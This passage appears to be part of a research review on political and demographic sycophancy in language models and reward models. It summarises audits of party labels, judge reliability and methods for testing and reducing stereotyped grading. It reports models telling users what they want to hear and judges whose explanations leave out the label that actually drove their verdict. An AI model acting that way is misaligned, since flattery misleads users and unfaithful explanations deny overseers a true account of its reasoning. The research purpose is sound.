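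Because these users voiced opinions but never named a party, the experiment can't show whether the word "Republican" alone would change an answer about the climate.

### One sentence about the user's party

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested party labels directly. Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three questionnaires that researchers often use to measure political bias. The first was the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with. The second was a 25-question Pew Research Center quiz that sorts people into political types. The third was a set of 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys, for which the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered. The parties differed by more than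 0.2 on the researchers' measure for only 293 of these questions.

The researchers then put the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each of the 500 most partisan survey questions. In another version, they replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". They counted how often each model's answer was closer to the Democrats' answers than to the Republicans'.

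| Who asks | Closer to Democrats, range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

On the Political Compass Test, the Republican sentence moved five of the six models from the left half of the scale to the right half, while GPT-4o stayed on the left.

A model could read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this can't be the whole explanation, but accept that it probably contributes. Putting "I am a conservative Republican" in a separate sentence would have made the result easier to interpret.

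They also report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. That ratio is unstable because the leftward shift is close to zero. Another of their analyses gives a ratio of about 13, and when they averaged four runs of the questions, the leftward shift disappeared.

The asymmetry also doesn't show that models are more sycophantic toward conservatives, because a model that starts on the left has more room to move right. A model that starts at 75% can rise only 25 points but can fall 75. If it rises to 90% for Democrats and falls to 30% for Republicans, it has moved 60% of the available distance in each direction. Törnberg and Schimmel also favor a ceiling explanation. They point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), but some correlation would be likely anyway with only six models and with the starting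 point included in the calculation of the shift.

### Who the model thinks is asking

The paper's title makes the bolder claim that models lean left in these tests partly because they assume the person testing them is on the left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an anonymous questioner wanted to hear, 75% of the time the models picked the one Democrats prefer, compared with 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of the anonymous questioner mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure.

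The same paper has evidence against this claim. When asked to place the anonymous questioner on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models gave an average of 3.9, close to the midpoint. If the lean came mostly from imagining a left-wing academic, introducing the questioner as a retiree or an ordinary American should have removed much of it. On the 30 most partisan questions, those introductions moved the answers away from the Democrats' by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 when the questioner was introduced as a conservative Republican. A model might also name the Democratic answer as the one the questioner wants simply because it treats that answer as correct.

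The models' response to a declared conservative is well established, and the imagined auditor is a plausible but minor part of the explanation. Either way, a single audit score describes how a model answers an anonymous questioner and is a poor guide to how it will answer a known Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel's recommendation to publish scores for several kinds of questioner seems right.

### Identity against opinion

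When a user says "this wage rise will ruin small businesses", a model that agrees is being sycophantic, but it doesn't have to guess anything about the user. If the model is told only that the user is a conservative, it has to guess their opinion before it can agree. That guess comes from a stereotype, and it will be wrong for a conservative who supports the wage rise.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a user's political identity from that of a stated opinion. They wrote 450 short news items, including the minimum-wage example above, with evidence for both sides of a policy question, and asked 13 models to comment on them. The prompt contained a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Three language models rated the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

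Both kinds of information shifted the comments, but which one mattered more depended on the model. The table shows the gap between each model's furthest-right and furthest-left shifts. A negative number means the model moved against the user's opinion.

| Model | Gap from identity | Gap from opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

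Across the 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (a rank correlation of −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would have made Kimi look hard to influence. The identity gaps are slightly inflated relative to the opinion gaps, because they compare the highest and lowest of nine groups, while the opinion gaps compare only two opinions.

The "identity" in this study is a paragraph describing one of the nine groups in a Pew typology. The one for "Faith and Flag Conservatives" says that they favor restricting abortion, prefer military strength to diplomacy and strongly support Donald Trump. A model given this paragraph has to infer less about the user's views than one given only the word "Republican". The prompt also told the models that they were writing for this user and must not mention the user's background, which encourages them to tailor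 the comment without showing it.

When the prompt contained both an identity and an opinion, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts. In some cases the shift matched the identity and ran against the opinion's intended direction. When a "Committed Conservative" voiced an opinion meant to be left-leaning, Kimi and GPT-OSS 120B still moved about 7 points to the right. The models may have given more weight to the stereotype than to the stated opinion, or the opinion may actually have leaned right. Some opinions may have argued the wrong side. In one published example, a member of the "Outsider Left" is meant to argue the right-leaning side on family leave but calls for paid leave to be "a right, not a favor".

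The judges also flagged comments for leaving out one side's facts or arguments: 9% when no information about the user was given, 20% when the user's identity was given and 28% when the user's opinion was given. Identity alone therefore more than doubled the rate of these omissions, which are the closest this study comes to measuring a change in the facts.

### How far to trust the stance ratings

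Fu's team and Timoneda both used language models to rate political stance. Fu's team had three volunteers from their lab rate 100 of the comments, and the volunteers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the model judges' averages, so the judges' ratings account for about 39% of the variation in the human ones. Those comments came from the hardest condition, which included both an identity and an opinion, and where the judges agreed least with each other. In Timoneda's study, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with one human coder's, and 78% were within a point of the coder's.

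The judges agree with one another more than they agree with people. The scores from Timoneda's two judges had a correlation of 0.92. But high agreement between models can come from a shared mistake. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges chosen for their different political leanings also agreed closely, yet all of them rated a deliberately balanced answer as somewhat left-leaning. It scored 15.5 on average, compared with 50.1 for a clearly left-wing answer and −62.3 for a clearly right-wing one.

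A constant mistake cancels out when researchers compare the same model's answers to two users, and random errors shrink in averages over hundreds of answers. Fu's judges didn't see who the user was, so they couldn't have been reacting to the label. On this evidence, I would trust the direction of the large shifts, but not small differences between models. Törnberg and Schimmel's main results avoid these errors because their models answered multiple-choice questions.

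### Exaggerated partisans

A grader that knows the user's party has to estimate what members of that party want, and models tend to overestimate how far apart the parties are. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) used ten questions from the long-running American National Election Studies survey. For each question, respondents had placed themselves on a scale and guessed where each party stood. The researchers asked several models, now old, to guess the parties' positions too. These are the averages for health insurance, on a scale from 1 (government plan) to 7 (private insurance).

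| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans' own positions | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.80 |
| Respondents' guesses | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 |
| Llama 2 70B's guesses | 7.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3.5's guesses | 6.90 | 2.30 | 4.60 |

Averaged over the ten questions, the real gap was 1.1 points, the gap in respondents' guesses was 1.5, and GPT-4's was about 3.

Jeoung and colleagues explain this with the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people mistake what is distinctive about a group for what is typical of it. For example, only about 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, but it seems typically Irish because it is so much rarer elsewhere. On defense spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, the middle of the scale, but the most distinctive was 6, which Republicans chose 2.4 times as often as Democrats. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans at 6.7, while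 their real average was 4.7.

Some of the exaggeration may come from what the models are compared with. A party's platform can be more extreme than its average voter, so a model that places "the Republican Party" to the right of individual Republicans isn't necessarily wrong. Comparing the models with respondents who guessed about the parties avoids this problem. But the survey goes back decades, so a model that describes today's parties will look extreme beside answers from a less divided time.

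Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that newer models still overshoot. Their Republican sentence moved answers 0.15 further from those of real Democrats but only 0.08 closer to those of real Republicans. The two numbers should be about equal if the models had moved from the typical Democrat's position to the typical Republican's. The difference could mean that the models went past the typical Republican, or that they started somewhat to the right of the typical Democrat.

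Suppose a grader is choosing for a Republican user between a one-sided case for private health insurance, at 6 on the scale, and a more balanced answer at 4. Republicans average 4.9, almost midway between the two. If they prefer whichever answer is closer to their own view, and their views follow a bell curve, about half would choose each. A grader that wrongly places Republicans at 6.9 would choose the one-sided answer for them nearly every time.

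### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have told graders a user's party and then had them score fixed political answers. Elle's steering tests come close, but the reward models scored survey options rather than answers written for a user. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a model assess the same writing after the user says they like or dislike it, which is a label swap with an opinion in place of the label. It also has a model predict whether liberal or conservative Americans would receive an answer more favorably, and an exaggerated picture of partisans would distort that prediction.

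Graders reward agreement once they know the user's opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincing answer that confirms a user's mistake to a correct one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), model judges favored the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Neither result shows how a party label alone would affect graders, and Fu's table is a good reason not to assume that it would have the same effect as a stated opinion.

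The missing label swap could use the minimum-wage question and three pairs of answers. The answers in one pair would differ only in framing, in another only in stance, and in the third only in whether they report the rise in earnings correctly. Graders would choose an answer from each pair for a Democrat, for a Republican and for a user whose party they don't know. Democrats and Republicans would then choose for themselves. Collecting these choices is feasible, since *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a similar task, in which people rated pairs of political explanations written with and without access to their own chat history.

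For the pairs that differ in framing or stance, the excess would be the grader's contrast between the parties minus the users' own contrast. Any contrast in the grader's scores would be excess for the pair with the false claim.

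## Testing a grader and reducing the effect

The label swap outlined for political answers would work for any group. It requires a list of questions, two fixed answers to each, a grader, and people from each group to say which answer they prefer.

### Setting up the test

A developer who wants to test whether a grader favors simplified answers for older users first needs questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on age, such as how a heat pump can warm a house in winter. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,582 pairs of prompts, identical except for the race or gender mentioned, into three classes. Cooking instructions should be the same for everybody, the answer to a request for notable female filmmakers should depend on the gender, and advice before a blind date could reasonably differ or stay the same. A test should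 start with questions like the one about cooking, because a change in the grader's verdict is hardest to justify there.

Each question gets a standard answer and a tailored one, and both stay the same throughout the test. The two answers should differ only in level, only in tone or only in substance, with a separate pair for each.

The grader then compares each pair several times, with a different note about the user each time:

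- no information
- an irrelevant fact, such as that the user owns a cat
- a group label, such as "the user is 75" or "the user is 30"
- a stated need, such as "please keep it simple"
- a label together with a need that contradicts the stereotype.

The description that mentions a cat shows how much the grader's scores change when any description is added. The label has to describe the user and appear with the question. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025), researchers instead put "I am a woman." at the start of the answers, which a grader could take as a fact about whoever wrote the answer.

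The grader should see each pair in both orders. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), which concerns choices between two equally qualified candidates from different groups, reports that the order of the candidates also affected the outcome. Averaging the two orders cancels a general preference for whichever answer comes first. However, a grader that always picks the first answer will have a tailoring preference of zero for every user, so it will look fair even though its verdicts are useless. The developer should therefore also report how often the verdict stays the same when the order changes.

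Repeated runs show how much the grader varies by chance, but they can't replace more questions. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested how small changes to an application affected seven models' decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They used between 766 and 2,500 applications per change, and most of the biases they found in hiring were only 3 to 5 percentage points. Their statistical test, McNemar's, uses only the cases where the decision changed, and checks whether more of them changed in one direction than a coin toss would produce. For a reasonable (80%) chance of detecting an effect, the number of questions needed is roughly

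$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,D}{\delta^2}$$

where $D$ is the share of questions on which the label changes the verdict and $\delta$ is the net shift towards one answer. If the label changes 15% of verdicts, detecting a net shift of 5 points takes about 470 questions, and a shift of 3 points takes about 1,300. Testing many labels takes more, because some will seem to matter by chance.

Human graders should see each pair of answers only once, with a randomly chosen label. A grader who compared the same two answers for a 75-year-old and then for a 30-year-old would guess the purpose of the test.

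Finally, people in each age group choose between the same answers for themselves. The margin of error on the contrast between the groups is about 20 points either way with 200 independent choices per group, and about 10 with 800. A short quiz afterwards would show whether the simplified answer taught them less, which they may not notice.

### Reading the results

Here is an invented set of results. Each number is the simplified answer's wins minus its losses, in percentage points.

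| Note about the user | Grader | Users themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20 | – |
| Owns a cat | −18 | – |
| Is 75 | +40 | −10 |
| Is 30 | −30 | −25 |
| Asked for a simple answer | +80 | +70 |
| Is 75 and asked for technical detail | −10 | −65 |

The grader's contrast between the age groups is 70 points and the users' contrast is 15. The excess of 55 is well beyond the margin of error, so this is stereotyped scoring. If the older users had preferred the simplified answer by 35 points and the younger ones had rejected it by 30, the users' contrast would have been 65. The remaining excess of 5 would be too small to distinguish from zero, and the grader's tailoring would look justified.

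The grader follows requests for simple answers well, so it has no general trouble judging simplicity. The last row shows the most serious failure. These users asked for technical detail, but the grader only slightly prefers the detailed answer, so the label has cancelled much of the request's effect.

The row with no information helps locate the problem. Compared with that row, the grader moves 60 points for the older user and only 10 for the younger one. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that judges without a profile already matched some groups better than others, so the row isn't a neutral standard.

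Refusals need to be reported separately. Dropping them is harmless if they are rare and spread evenly across the labels, but Llama 3.1 405B's refusals in the test by Weissburg and colleagues were frequent and uneven. A developer can report the refusal rate for each label, then calculate the tailoring preference twice, first counting every refusal as a choice of the simplified answer and then counting every refusal as a choice of the standard answer. If a grader refuses 10% of the time and otherwise prefers the simplified answer by 20 points, the true figure lies between 8 and 28. If it refuses 90% of the time, the range runs from −88 to +92, which is too wide to show anything except that the grader usually refuses.

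Passing one version of the test isn't enough. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that two measures of gender bias ranked reward models quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.38. Repeating the test with a second set of answers by a different writer would be a sensible check.

### Part of the test, on a reward model

Demir and colleagues ran a similar test on a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2. They took prompts for which race and gender shouldn't matter and had a small language model write 16 answers to each version. They kept only the answers with no racial or gendered words to swap. The reward model then scored each answer twice, once as a reply to each version of the prompt.

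| Change in the prompt | Gain for answers written for a white or male user | Gain for answers written for a Black or female user |
|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Female to male | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Identical answers scored higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male user. The gain was larger for answers the model had written for white or male users, so the label affected the ranking of answers as well as penalizing the other groups. The difference between the two columns is the contrast in tailoring preference, 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender.

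These effects are small. The gap between two scores from such a model determines the odds of it choosing one answer over the other. Given two otherwise equal answers, the reward model would choose the one written for the user's own group about 52% of the time for race and 54% for gender. However, the answers probably differed very little, because the model that wrote them had first been fine-tuned on conversations that never referred to people.

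The experiment included no user ratings. Counting the whole contrast as excess assumes the researchers were right that race and gender were irrelevant to these prompts. The scores also don't show why the reward model rated the matching answers higher. Those answers may have been simpler, warmer or just worded differently. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far from a model built only to score answers.

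### Names, labels and chat histories disagree

The test above uses explicit labels, and other demographic cues might give a different result. Two large studies compared several cues, but in both, the models mostly gave advice instead of grading answers.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, asked seven models 1,666 questions on subjects such as symptoms, salaries and who was at fault in a quarrel. They signalled the user's age, gender or race in six ways, and checked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found statistically significant differences in 1 combination when the signal was a name in the developer's instructions, in 9 when it was a real chat history, and in 20 when it was a label in the user's own message, such as "I am a woman".

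Which groups differed also depended on the cue. Chat histories mattered in 9 cases, but another cue led to exactly the same differences in only 2 of them. On two of the tasks, chat histories and explicit labels produced opposite differences between Black and White users. But the study used just five chat histories per group and didn't control their topics, so some of the differences between groups may have come from what those few people happened to discuss.

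In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, including GPT-5.2. They used names, dialect, chat histories and labels to signal race, and the same cues except dialect to signal gender. The prompts asked for medical, legal or salary advice that shouldn't depend on race or gender. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two racial cues gave clearly opposite results, one favoring Black users and another White users. The same was true of gender.

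An audit with a single cue would have given a different direction of racial bias from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time, about as often as if a coin toss had decided each cue's direction. The result for gender was 22.6%. With so many prompts, even tiny gaps count as clear, so many of these reversals probably involve differences that hardly matter to a user.

Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to guess each user's race, which helps explain the disagreement. GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the users labelled Black, but only 9 to 36% of those with typically Black names (depending on the list of names), 10% of those who wrote in a Black dialect and fewer than 2% of those with a Black user's chat history. The smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, never guessed that a dialect speaker was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed any other model's, so the wording itself must have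 affected the advice without any visible guess about race.

Both teams recommend using several cues and prefer natural ones, such as chat histories, to explicit labels. That is good advice for testing chatbots, because few users state their race before asking a medical question. But a grader's instructions often contain a user profile, and there an explicit label is the realistic cue. A developer should test whatever the grader will receive in use. If that is a whole conversation, the developer should also ask the grader to guess the user's group, because the conversation's subject or style alone can change a verdict.

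### Explanations leave the label out

Asking graders to explain their verdicts and looking for mentions of the user's age doesn't work well, judging by *The Judge Who Never Admits*, though it would be much easier. The researchers gave six models, all now old, 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. A line after each text described its author, for example as old or young. The researchers then swapped the two descriptions and measured how much more often each model chose the first text with one description than with the other.

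All six judges favored texts by supposedly old authors. For stories, the preference was 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 8 for GPT-4o, and none of the judges' explanations mentioned age. For factual answers, age was absent from four judges' explanations and appeared in about 8% of the other two's. Education had the largest single effect, shifting Qwen3 235B's choice of story by 74 points towards "educated" authors, but only 13% of that model's explanations mentioned education.

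The test found no systematic effect of gender. The shifts ranged from 6 points towards women to 4 points towards men, and no judge mentioned gender. A bias could still exist, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the measure and 100 pairs are too few to detect a small effect. Judges can also mention a label that makes little difference. Qwen3 235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, although the net shift in those verdicts was only 3 points.

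These labels described the answer's author, not the user, but the experiment shows that a demographic label can change a verdict even when the explanation doesn't mention it.

The judges gave only a brief reason, but Arcuschin and colleagues found the same problem in models that reasoned before deciding. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when a sentence in the application said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where that sentence changed the decision. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found only a limited correlation, below 0.6 in most cases, between bias in five models' reasoning and bias in their answers. A developer should therefore compare the verdicts under different labels and use the explanations for ideas about the cause.

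### Hiding the label

The obvious remedy is to withhold the user's group from the grader, which prevents the label from biasing the verdict and adds no running cost. But this also removes context, which matters for health and money questions where a safe answer depends on the user's circumstances. A developer can keep the relevant details, such as a history of anorexia, and delete the rest, such as the user's religion.

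Hiding the label fails when the text reveals the group anyway. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, simulated conversations with three small open-weight models about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect which group the model associated with the user. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of Gemma 2 9B's conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

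Llama assigned some users the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, even though they had stated their gender at the start. When users hadn't stated their group and the models were asked outright which group a user belonged to, they named the stereotyped one in at most 2% of replies. These conversations contained one stereotyped topic after another, so a single question about heat pumps would reveal much less about the user.

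Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by adjusting their internal activity. Shifting it towards the group the user had stated worked well, but shifting it towards "no information" mostly failed, and some replies mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. Developers therefore can't rely on being able to remove a model's inferences about a user.

Telling a grader to ignore the label is not enough either. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports an experiment in which two models made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, both with and without the person's race and gender. The table shows how far the informed decisions were from the blind ones on average, in log-odds of a "yes".

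| Instruction with the informed version | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as you would if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the decisions further from the blind ones, though some of that movement was a general push towards "yes", which would cancel out in a comparison between groups. The instructions reduced some differences between groups, but both models still favored Black people under all three, and two left Qwen favoring women slightly more than before.

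Demir and colleagues measured stereotyping in written answers by asking judges to imagine the same prompt with the race or gender swapped and say whether their assessment would change. If models are bad at imagining what they would decide without a fact, they may also be bad at imagining what they would decide with a different one. Running both versions of the prompt is more reliable.

Christian and Mazor found a better method. They gave the model the decision of a second copy of itself that was not given the person's race or gender. The model usually adopted that decision, and no significant bias towards any group remained. This takes an extra run and adds some delay. It also depends on good redaction, which models did badly themselves. When GPT-4.1 had to ignore race and gender and wrote its own requests to the copy, a third still contained gendered pronouns. For grading, a developer could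 use the blind verdict directly, with an informed verdict as a second opinion where the user's circumstances matter.

### Removing only what doesn't matter

Zhang and colleagues presented identity-robust generation at the ACL conference in 2026. The method is meant to delete irrelevant identity labels while keeping relevant ones. For example, it might delete the first phrase of "As a high school student, I wonder which European countries use the euro."

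In the first stage, a small model finds phrases that describe the user's identity, here "high school student". A language model then checks whether removing the phrase would change the information the answer needs. Removing it wouldn't, so the phrase counts as irrelevant.

In the second stage, if the phrase is irrelevant to the question, a language model rewrites the question without it ("Which European countries use the euro?"), and the answering model replies to the new version.

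In an optional third stage, a model adapts the style of the finished answer for a high school student without changing its content. A further check then compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, the user gets the original answer.

The researchers tested the first two stages with their three models and 18 identities on four sets of questions, covering facts, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and unsafe requests. These stages reduced the differences in performance between identities by 66.3% on average. Instructions not to rely on the user's identity had less consistent effects, and often increased the differences on unsafe requests.

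The 66% reduction is less impressive in absolute terms. With Llama 3.3 70B on factual questions, the typical deviation from the average fell from about 0.9 to 0.15 percentage points. Some reduction was also inevitable, because deleting the labels leaves all 18 users asking the same question. Deletion did little harm, which is the more useful finding. Accuracy stayed within about a point of the model's accuracy when nobody stated an identity, and 98.8% of 500 rewritten questions were right in a manual check. In one of the errors, the method deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

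Zhang and colleagues tested this method on answers to questions with objective solutions, not on graders. The first two stages should carry over to grading easily, since a developer could rewrite the question before the grader sees it and leave the two answers alone. I would leave out the third stage, which writes at different reading levels for high school students and people with doctorates. It checks that the meaning survives, but not that the student wanted simpler language. In grading, it could bring back the stereotype that the earlier stages removed. The method also recognizes only explicit statements of identity, so it would miss a group that the user's style or interests reveal.

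### Stated needs and separate scores

A developer can replace "the user left school at 16" with "the user wants an explanation without technical terms", provided the user said so. This keeps the information the grader needs and removes the need to guess from what people who left school at 16 are assumed to want. If a model infers the preference from the user's education instead, the stereotype remains and is harder to spot.

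Graders sometimes mishandle stated needs too. In the test by Liu and colleagues, for example, judges missed planted errors. Nobody has compared labels with stated needs on the same answers, which the test above would do. Relying on stated needs also requires users to say what they want, and many won't bother.

Another option is to score correctness and fit separately. One grader checks the facts without knowing who asked, and another scores how well the answer meets the user's stated needs. The correctness score then can't drop because the user is poor, and a false answer can't make up for its errors by being easy to read. The first grader must still be given any facts about the user that change the correct answer, such as high blood pressure in a question about coffee.

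Splitting the grading between two graders takes two runs instead of one, and someone must decide how much each score counts. It also leaves stereotypes about fit in place if the second grader sees a group label. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* describes such a split, but I know of no experiment that measures how much stereotyped scoring it removes. Demir and colleagues score substance, assumed ability, tone and unrequested remarks about identity separately. If a grader rewards the wrong kind of tailoring, these scores would at least show which kind.

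### Abstaining, retraining and asking

A grader could abstain when it isn't confident. In the survey test by Dong and colleagues, accepting only GPT-4's high-certainty guesses would have improved accuracy but left about five in six cases undecided. Certainty is also a poor guide if it comes from a stereotype. It might be better to check whether the verdict changes when the label describing the user is removed, because a change shows that the grader is relying on the label, whatever confidence it reports. People from the user's group could judge those cases instead. Developers should also check whether the grader abstains more often for some groups, since that would leave less evidence about how well a system serves those groups.

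Retraining can limit the damage from a biased grader. When Demir and colleagues trained a small model with the Skywork reward model, ordinary training made its answers more helpful but also made them differ more by race and gender. In OpenAI's study of names, harmful stereotypes became rarer during a similar stage of training, so the outcome seems to depend on the grader and on what researchers measure.

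The most successful of their four remedies took the answers the model wrote for men and for women, swapped the gendered words so that both sets referred to the same person, and scored both as replies to the same prompt. Training then penalized any gap between the average scores. This remedy kept most of the gain in helpfulness and got the best ratings from the judges, but it requires training runs with paired prompts and leaves the reward model as biased as before. None of the four remedies restored the even-handedness the model had before this training.

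Of these remedies, only asking users can show what they prefer. Detecting a slight preference this way is slow and expensive because of the margins of error above, but a lopsided preference shows up quickly. In the hospital study by Friedland and colleagues, 45 patients were enough to show that hardly anyone wanted elderspeak. Users' choices should determine only level and tone, and correctness should be checked separately.

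Users can also decide what a grader or chatbot learns about them. Neplenbroek and colleagues argue that systems should tell users when they have inferred their identity and let users control whether and how it is used. If a 75-year-old could replace her age in the profile with "I used to install boilers", the grader would have a much better reason to choose the detailed answer about heat pumps.
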